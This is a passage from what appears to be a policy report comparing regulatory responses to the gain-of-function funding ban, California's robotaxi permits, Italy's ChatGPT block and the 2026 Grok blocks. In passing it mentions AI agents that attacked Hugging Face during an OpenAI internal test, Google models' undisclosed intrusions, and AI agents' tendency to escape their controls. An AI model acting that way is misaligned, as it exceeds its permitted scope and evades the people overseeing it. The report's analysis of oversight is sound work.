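The Biden administration had tried to fix the system with a policy in May 2024 that covered more pathogens and experiments than the 2017 review, though fewer than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy deserved an A minus, but he was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects. Epstein made the more serious criticism that the policy had dropped the principle that scientists should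 not build a pandemic pathogen that was unlikely to arise naturally.

Universities prepared to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blamed the Biden administration for "insufficient levels of oversight", although the review process then in force dated from Trump's first year in office. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* criticised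 the order's justification.

The halt affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and is treatable, so the 2017 review would probably not have covered most of this work. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to altering a pathogen.

### From a halt to a funding ban

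The replacement took more than fourteen months instead of 120 days. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) indefinitely prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The category covers work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Work that might fall into the category can go ahead if a new review body first finds that it does not.

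| | 2017 review | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Pathogens covered** | Enhanced versions of those likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | Any biological agent |
| **Reviewers** | An anonymous group in the health department | One body for the whole government, which must provide its members' names |
| **What they assess** | Whether the benefits justify the risks and the laboratory can manage them | Whether the project stays outside the banned category |
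| **Public information** | General descriptions of the few projects reviewed | A yearly report on the body's recommendations |

The 2026 policy corrects several faults that GAO found in the old review and strengthens enforcement. The review body may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern. A researcher whose work may have entered the banned category must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, and a laboratory can lose federal funding for up to five years over violations. But the agencies that fund the research will set up the "independent" review body, and government officials will sit on it.

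The larger change is that laboratories can no longer get permission for the most dangerous work by taking better precautions, as they could under graduated authorisation. A laboratory's safety plan must now explain how it will avoid the banned research altogether. Officials still have some discretion in deciding what counts as dangerous, because they are asked in a footnote to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm.

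This is a ban on funding, so a company can still do the same research with private money, and stopping that would require a law. Institutions that take federal money must report any such work they do with other funds. Scientists may still use computers to design new biological agents. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government would monitor the use of AI in biology rather than refuse to fund it.

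The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes a report in which Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk a ban on research that helps prevent and treat illness.

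NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the suspended projects would stay paused until the agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed. The body was due by 18 October. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, mid-November in one passage and mid-January 2027 in another. Even if the guidance arrived by the earlier deadline, a tuberculosis researcher would have waited about a year and a half to learn whether the project was allowed.

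Ordinary laboratory work is still subject to precautions that depend on its risk. In August, NIH (2026) proposed replacing its recombinant DNA guidelines with rules that would cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

### Whether a better review could have prevented the ban

The officials behind the ban blame the old system. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in a statement carried by VOA that the government was "replacing weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". The officials had reasons to blame the old system, but the record supports much of their criticism. When people asked what protected them from an accident, the health department could point to a handful of reviews by anonymous officials whose advice NIH was free to reject. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*,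 presented the ban as part of a promise of "strong and transparent oversight". The department could have made its oversight strong and transparent years earlier without banning any research.

Yet the suspected laboratory was in China. A stricter American review might have stopped American money from reaching it, but could not have established what happened there. Germany's careful inspection of its own reactors similarly did little to help after the accident at Fukushima. A pandemic that killed millions of people would also have created pressure for action under almost any system. The government abandoned the stricter 2024 review policy before anyone could see whether it worked, which supports this view. But that policy came four years after the pandemic began, when many people had already lost trust, so it is weak evidence about what a strong review in 2019 would have achieved.

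A better review probably could not have prevented the demand for a ban, but it might have limited the response. The 2014 halt named three groups of viruses and affected 21 projects. If the department had spent the following years publicly sorting risky experiments from safe ones, officials in 2025 could have suspended the risky ones and would have found it harder to justify stopping work on tuberculosis. Instead, they had only four reviewed projects to guide them, and they used a much broader definition.

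Uncertainty about the virus's origin did not protect the research either. Proof that the virus came from animals would have weakened the case for a ban, and proof that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory would have drawn attention to how scientists collect and store viruses as well as how they alter them. Without proof, people could go on believing the explanation they found most alarming. Scientists could not rule out their field's responsibility, and the government acted without waiting for anyone to establish it.

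## Driverless taxis and California's permit steps

California's officials have had much more practice regulating driverless cars than federal officials had reviewing pathogen research. They have issued permits since 2014 and have withdrawn or narrowed some of them after accidents. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are AI systems that operate on public streets among people who never agreed to take part, so they are a closer test of graduated authorisation for AI than reactors or crops.

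### The permits

Two state agencies issue permits for driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also licenses hired cars with drivers, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

A company first tests with a safety driver at the wheel who can take over. It then tests with nobody at the wheel, and finally applies for a deployment permit to offer a service to the public. Its driverless permits cover only the conditions it has designed the cars for, such as certain areas, types of road, speeds and weather. The table shows the main requirements for cars and other light vehicles under the rules that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) announced in April.

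| DMV permit | What the company may do | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing with a safety driver** | Test anywhere in the state | Trained drivers with good driving records |
| **Driverless testing** | Test with nobody at the wheel, in approved conditions | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe |
| **Deployment** | Serve the public, in approved conditions | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, and an updated safety argument |

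The company also needs a CPUC permit to carry passengers. Pilot permits allow free rides and deployment permits allow paid ones, and both types are available with or without a safety driver. To offer driverless rides, the company must submit a passenger safety plan and update it before expanding. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, obtained the DMV's approval in 2025 to serve the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The CPUC did not approve the expansion until 14 August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

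The DMV can suspend or revoke a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The company's permission to carry passengers then lapses automatically, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision on the next round of rules.

By June 2026, only three companies had ever received a permit for driverless deployment, the last step. Six had received one for driverless testing, and 36 held a permit to test with a driver. These figures come from the California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

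The same briefing shows that the steps used to be weaker than they looked. Until April 2026, no rule required a company to drive a set distance at one step before applying for the next. To charge passengers, it had to certify that its cars could obey the rules of the road. Companies had to send crash reports to the DMV during testing but not after deployment, when more of the public was exposed, although they still had to report crashes to the federal government.

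The new mileage requirement is an improvement, but it is still too low to reveal rare, fatal faults. The United States has roughly one traffic death per 80 million miles driven, about 1,600 times the distance a company must drive at each step.

### Cruise loses its permits

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected for months, citing emergency calls about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. Within days, Cruise cars stalled at junctions and obstructed emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. It considered both too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

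On the evening of 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian on a crossing in central San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, braked hard and stopped. The car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. The California DMV (2023) stated in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it to officials, but that a poor internet connection had interfered in some meetings. Staff knew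 about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on the video to show it.

On 24 October the DMV indefinitely suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*.

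Because the DMV gave both grounds, it is hard to know whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had given an honest account. The dragging alone was serious enough to justify a suspension. But the DMV had responded to Cruise's earlier failures by negotiating, and it could hardly negotiate another reduction with a company whose evidence it no longer trusted. Regulators in a permit scheme depend on the company for much of what they know, so hiding an accident undermines the case for every permit the company holds. Google faced no such penalty in 2026 for failing to disclose its models' intrusions promptly, because it had not needed a permit to run the models.

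Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned the following month. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise never regained its driverless permits.

Waymo kept operating after Cruise's suspension. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and by September 2025 it was carrying 1.37 million passengers a month there. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney had again called on the CPUC to reverse the "unlimited expansion" of driverless cars, including Waymo's (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The CPUC did not, and its approval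 of Waymo survived a legal challenge.

### A death in Arizona

In 2018 Arizona had no comparable permits, and its governor, Doug Ducey, had invited developers to test there with few conditions. In December 2016 the taxi company Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because the cars had people at the wheel. California's DMV cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber accepted Ducey's invitation and promptly moved them to Arizona by lorry.

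On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had recently cut each car's crew from two people to one. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, found that the probable cause was the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

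Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona. The suspension applied only to Uber, and Waymo began selling rides near Phoenix that December. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

California's permit rules might have prevented Herzberg's death. Uber would have had to train its drivers to the state's standard and report how often they took over from the software. But the car that killed her already had a safety driver, as California's first permit step requires, and California did not require a second person.

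The political result is more awkward for supporters of graduated authorisation. After a robotaxi killed somebody in Arizona, which had almost no rules, the governor withdrew one company's permission by letter while the others carried on. California had a similar outcome five years later. Arizona's case suggests that officials don't need a permit system to have a remedy short of a ban.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

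The main peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which Kusano and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Kusano and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's rate for each type with that of human drivers in the same areas.

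The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 96 per cent fewer that injured someone (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92 per cent less frequent, and those involving cyclists 82 per cent. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers. Across all types, crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death were 85 per cent less frequent, but the interval was wide (39 to 99 per cent) because Waymo had had so few.

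The study could be biased because Waymo employees wrote it. They chose the human benchmark and had to estimate how many minor injuries people never report to the police. If that estimate is too high, human drivers look worse than they are. Such an error probably doesn't explain the airbag result, because people almost always notice when an airbag goes off. Companies must also report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check Waymo's count. The evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do seems strong, though the exact percentages are less certain.

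The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so a study of that size cannot show whether Waymo causes more or fewer. The study also ended ten months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo has since published more favourable figures of its own, including a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. But those are averages over all its driving, which can hide a fault that appears only on one kind of road.

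### Back to the safety driver on freeways

In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven more Waymo cars did the same in the Bay Area, passing between the cones that closed the lane. Waymo told federal regulators that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to the company's report quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

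Waymo took its cars off freeways that month and recalled nearly 3,900 of them in June. It was the company's sixth recall, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). Another recall that spring concerned cars driving into flooded roads, and Waymo had briefly stopped all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of storms, according to SFist (2026). Federal regulators were examining how the cars behaved around school buses. In January, a Waymo car had hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car near a California school.

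Waymo returned to the freeways later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on a different freeway, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier corrections had not worked.

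The DMV could not have ordered this in 2023, before the April 2026 rules let it limit a company's fleet, area, speed, hours or weather, or require a safety driver, without taking away the whole permit. Waymo's taxis continued on ordinary streets. The company also stopped driverless freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where California has no authority. It said it was still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, which meant returning to the first permit step for that type of road.

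To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably recognise and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Newspapers called the order a ban (for example, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Kelety 2026), but it is a narrow suspension in the terms used here. It is probably the best example among these cases of a regulator matching the remedy to the fault.

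The Waymo case also shows that repairs can fail under supervision. Waymo had reported the problem, recalled its cars, changed the software and resumed service, but the problem recurred within months. Nobody was hurt in the November closure, but construction workers had been at risk. A stricter regulator might have asked for proof that the fix worked before the cars returned to the freeway the first time.

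### Failures that happen all at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in the road 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were once on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets.

Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one unfamiliar situation can disable hundreds of them at once, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. The seven cars that entered construction zones on the same day in May are a smaller example. Test miles are a poor way to find such failures, because a company could drive 50,000 miles in ten cars without learning what a thousand would do in a blackout.

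California was already writing rules that would help. Companies must now answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. They must also report whenever a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and say whether several got stuck at once. The DMV had previously learned of many such cases from social media and the news.

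Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty, and according to the California State Assembly's briefing, it is unclear what the DMV would do with one. Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety practices, said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, but that keeping count of violations might change its behaviour.

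### Who still opposes robotaxis

In 2023 activists opposed to robotaxis disabled some by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids in June 2025. People may have burned the Los Angeles cars more because they were convenient targets than because they were driverless, so those fires are uncertain evidence of attitudes to the technology.

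Organised opposition comes mainly from workers and city governments. California's legislature passed union-backed bills to require a human in large driverless lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. The April 2026 rules then allowed such lorries on the roads. San Francisco's taxi workers have asked the CPUC for a moratorium on commercial robotaxi service at airports. In October 2026, ride-hail drivers and local officials urged the CPUC to hand control to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

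Unions also asked for a local say in whether a suspended company may return. The CPUC's proposed decision of September 2026 would instead let CPUC staff restore passenger service once the DMV has reinstated the company and the company has shown that it has fixed the problem. This is quicker, but it excludes the cities where the cars operate. A better safety plan also will not reassure drivers who expect to lose work.

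Opponents have had more success where robotaxis were not yet operating. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, which would remove most of the commercial benefit. New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. There had been no serious robotaxi accident in either place.

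Surveys suggest that years of permits have not made most people comfortable with driverless cars. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 81 per cent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with them. But 61 per cent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. That is encouraging for supporters of regulation, though people may not predict their own reactions accurately.

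A survey by the University of California, Berkeley, which the California State Assembly also cites, found that 72.5 per cent of passengers trusted the cars, compared with 51 per cent of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists and 47 per cent of other drivers. People who distrust robotaxis are less likely to ride in one, so the rides did not necessarily create the trust. But the pattern resembles European opinion on GM food, where people who saw a benefit accepted more risk. Passengers can see that they benefit from robotaxis, while cyclists are exposed to the risk and may not notice if the cars make the street safer.

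### Did the permits contain the backlash?

California never banned robotaxis, despite a gruesome accident, a company that misled its regulator and a city government that wanted limits on the whole industry. The permit system is part of the reason. It let the DMV remove Cruise in a day and gave it an official reason to leave Waymo alone. Since April 2026 it has also allowed smaller remedies. These matter because by 2026 Waymo ran almost all of California's driverless taxi service, so suspending its whole permit would have come close to stopping the technology in the state.

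But the nature of the harm probably mattered more. A robotaxi usually injures one or two people at a time, in a known place, and everyone can see whose car it was. According to the California State Assembly, American companies reported 218 crashes with injuries and two deaths between 2021 and mid-2026, and only seven of the injuries were serious. Regulators can divide these figures by miles driven and compare the result with human drivers, who are involved in about 40,000 deaths a year. The worst plausible accident is also limited, since a fleet that fails completely can block a city's streets but cannot spread fallout across a continent. Arizona's experience supports this explanation, because officials there confined their response to one company even though the state had no permit steps.

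San Francisco would probably have restricted Waymo if state law had allowed it, but California's agencies could ignore the city. New York's governor, by contrast, needed the legislature to act, and it was unwilling. California's record may therefore partly reflect how few institutions opponents could pressure, as with France's nuclear industry.

It seems that small, countable harms kept demand for a ban weak, and that the permits then helped officials choose a proportionate response. For AI agents, regulators could copy the permits more easily than the conditions that made them work. They could limit an agent to certain tools or tasks, much as the DMV limits a car to certain roads, instead of blocking a whole service nationally, as Italy did with ChatGPT. But nobody knew for a week whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, and there is no agreed measure of harm from agents comparable to injuries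 per million miles. A regulator would need to identify the developer responsible and have such a measure in order to suspend that developer and reassure the public about the rest.

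## Italy's ChatGPT block and the 2026 blocks on Grok

California could suspend Cruise's robotaxis because the company needed a permit to run them. Chatbots generally need no permit, so millions of people may be using one before any regulator looks at it. Some governments have blocked popular AI services anyway. Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026. Each block covered one product, and each government lifted it after the company promised changes.

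### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, learned of this from the press, opened an inquiry and found more basic problems. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training on that data, ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms excluded children under 13.

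Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets an authority restrict a company's use of personal data. On 30 March the Garante's president used it to issue an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT there without processing that data, so it cut off its Italian users itself.

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, its managers spoke to the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company then asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April, and the order would stop applying once it did. The table groups the conditions with OpenAI's responses, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes.

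| Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| **Explain how training uses personal data, and show users this before they sign up** | Published a privacy policy and linked to it from the home, login and registration pages |
| **Stop relying on the contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data** | Relied on "legitimate interest", one of two alternatives the Garante had offered |
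| **Let people object to training on their data** | Added forms for objecting |
| **Let people correct false information about them, or have it erased if correction is impossible** | Accepted requests for erasure, and said it was still researching correction |
| **Ask users their age** | Turned away new users who gave an age under 13, and asked teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed |
| **Submit a plan for verifying ages by 31 May and start by 30 September** | Listed some options in May, and chose an outside company on 29 September |
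| **Run an information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante** | Placed notices and an interview in newspapers without agreeing them first |

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that the new objection form was open to users throughout the EU, so Italy's order had also changed the product in other EU countries.

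OpenAI was less cooperative once the service was back. The Garante strongly objected to the newspaper campaign, and OpenAI did not name the company that would verify ages until a day before the checks were due to start. Until then, a ten-year-old could get in by typing a false date of birth. The Garante had kept the right to intervene again, but it had given up its best means of pressure before OpenAI met the two hardest conditions.

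### The fine that did not last

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the whole decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU normally answers to the authority of the country where that base is. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, and the judge ruled that the Garante should then have handed over the case. The judge rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

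According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this had been the only final decision by any European authority about ChatGPT's launch. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal commentary on the judgment, argues that the Irish authority probably cannot punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case no authority can.

The block achieved more than the fine. After offering ChatGPT for four months without these protections, OpenAI introduced most of them in four weeks. The judgment also leaves room for similar blocks, because the judge noted that the GDPR still lets a national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases. A regulator may therefore find it easier to block a service for a month than to get a fine upheld in court.

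### What the block did to users

Many Italians looked for a way round the block. The easiest was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the block. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where users are, was about 9 per cent higher than expected that week.

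Their paper is better known for reporting that Italian programmers' output fell by half for two days. That figure covered only software releases on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. The chance that one of these users would release something on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of their work showed no clear change.

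Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain. It covered over 36,000 people during the last four working days before the block and the first four of the block. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block, perhaps because they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

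*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block until four weeks after it. Italian users' coding activity fell by 6.4 per cent relative to users in the other two countries, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT returned, Italian users reviewed and discussed one another's work 9.6 per cent more.

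The longer period makes this better evidence about the whole block, since four days may be too short for programmers to feel the loss of a tool. But only one country lost ChatGPT, so anything else that affected Italian programmers that April could look like an effect of the block. Programmers could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, so the studies measure the loss of one product rather than the loss of AI altogether.

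The block also affected finance. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Forecasts became less accurate, and the gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers asked for shares widened, which makes trading more expensive.

These harms seem modest for a month-long block, though they fell on people who had done nothing wrong. Determined users still got around the block, but this did not ruin the Garante's plan, because the order was aimed at OpenAI, which had lost its ordinary Italian customers.

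### Grok and the pictures

In late 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualised pictures of women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* explains that people could become victims without using Grok, because an ordinary photograph posted online was enough.

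X initially held its users responsible and warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. Malaysia's communications regulator wanted the product changed. According to Marketing-Interactive, it complained that the replies it received from X on 7 and 9 January 2026 relied on people reporting abuse and did not address the risks in Grok's design.

Indonesia's communications ministry was the first to block Grok, on 10 January, to protect "women, children, and the entire community" from fake pornography, and it asked X to explain itself (China Daily, *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images*, 2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January and said the block would stay until there were effective safeguards. The Philippines also blocked Grok that month but soon restored it. Experts interviewed for *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*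 (Ang, 2026) thought government action had probably been inevitable because such pictures had become so easy to make.

In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January. Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent abuse. APSN (2026) quoted an Indonesian ministry official, Alexander Sabar, who called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The ministry would keep checking X's measures.

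Other authorities left Grok running during their investigations, which took much longer. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry in January that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on the inquiry in October. The European Commission also investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December, Vergnolle called that investigation a critical test of whether the EU could enforce the law.

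### Permission after the fact

In all these cases the government authorised the service after launch, whereas a permit scheme normally requires authorisation first. The government stopped the service, and the company had to promise or make changes to have it restored. Italy's nine conditions resemble the terms of a licence, and Indonesia's continuing checks resemble the monitoring that comes with one.

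Blocking a product after release, like Arizona's suspension of Uber, requires no permit scheme and doesn't delay harmless products with a review. But the product is tested on the public, and the regulator has to write its conditions in a hurry. California's regulators ask for evidence that a car is safe before it carries passengers, whereas Indonesia restored Grok based on a written commitment.

Sometimes the threat of a court order is enough to make a company change what it does. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked a court to halt X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed the next month to stop permanently, and no user lost access to anything.

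### Whether the safeguards held

OpenAI's changes were easy to check, because anyone could see whether a form or a privacy policy was on the website. X's changes were harder to check, because even if Grok refuses a thousand test requests from a regulator, a user may still find wording that works.

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such pictures still on Grok's platform. Some may have dated from before the pledge, so this is better evidence of a failure to remove old pictures than of a failed filter. Either way, X had not solved the problem four months after Indonesia lifted its block. Conditions for lifting a block depend on a government's willingness to block the service again, and reblocking is harder once people are using the service again.

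Demands for stronger rules continued after the service was restored. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make nude pictures of real people, took effect in the first week of December. It covers only that use of AI, and image generators in general remain legal. The narrow ban was probably easier to write because the harm was easy to separate from the technology's other uses.

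### Where bargaining fails

A government can bargain only with a company that it can identify and that wants customers in that country. OpenAI and X met both conditions, as did Anthropic when a US order interrupted access to two of its models in June 2026, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did not. The Garante blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the block was still in force in March 2026 because the company had not engaged with the GDPR's requirements. A suspension can last indefinitely if the company has no interest in ending it. Italians can also download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers.

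Indonesia's block also could not stop someone in another country from using Grok to alter a photograph of an Indonesian woman. Only a change to Grok could prevent that, so the block was useful mainly as pressure on X.

The company must also be able to fix the fault. OpenAI could add an age question in a few weeks, but it could not make ChatGPT stop saying false things about people. The Garante had allowed for this by accepting the erasure of false personal data where correction was technically impossible. If it had insisted on a chatbot that made no such errors, ChatGPT might have stayed blocked in Italy for years. An AI agent's tendency to escape its controls may be just as hard to remove.

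Bargaining also starts only after the harm, which is a serious weakness when the harm is large or permanent. X could change Grok, but it could not delete every picture that people had already copied.

No government could have bargained with the developer behind the attack on Hugging Face until OpenAI admitted its part. After that, a government could have threatened to block ChatGPT until the company changed how it ran its internal tests. But it would have needed a law that allowed this, since the Garante's power covers only personal data. A block would also have cut off millions of users because of a test they knew nothing about.

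## The staged release of Claude Mythos and the US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos, its most capable family of models in 2026, to a small group of vetted organisations first and planned a public release later, although no law required this staged approach. The chatbots that Italy and Indonesia blocked, by contrast, were already open to everyone. In June the US government still issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from every user, even though the models had caused no publicly known harm. The episode is the most direct test so far of staged release by a frontier developer.

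### Project Glasswing

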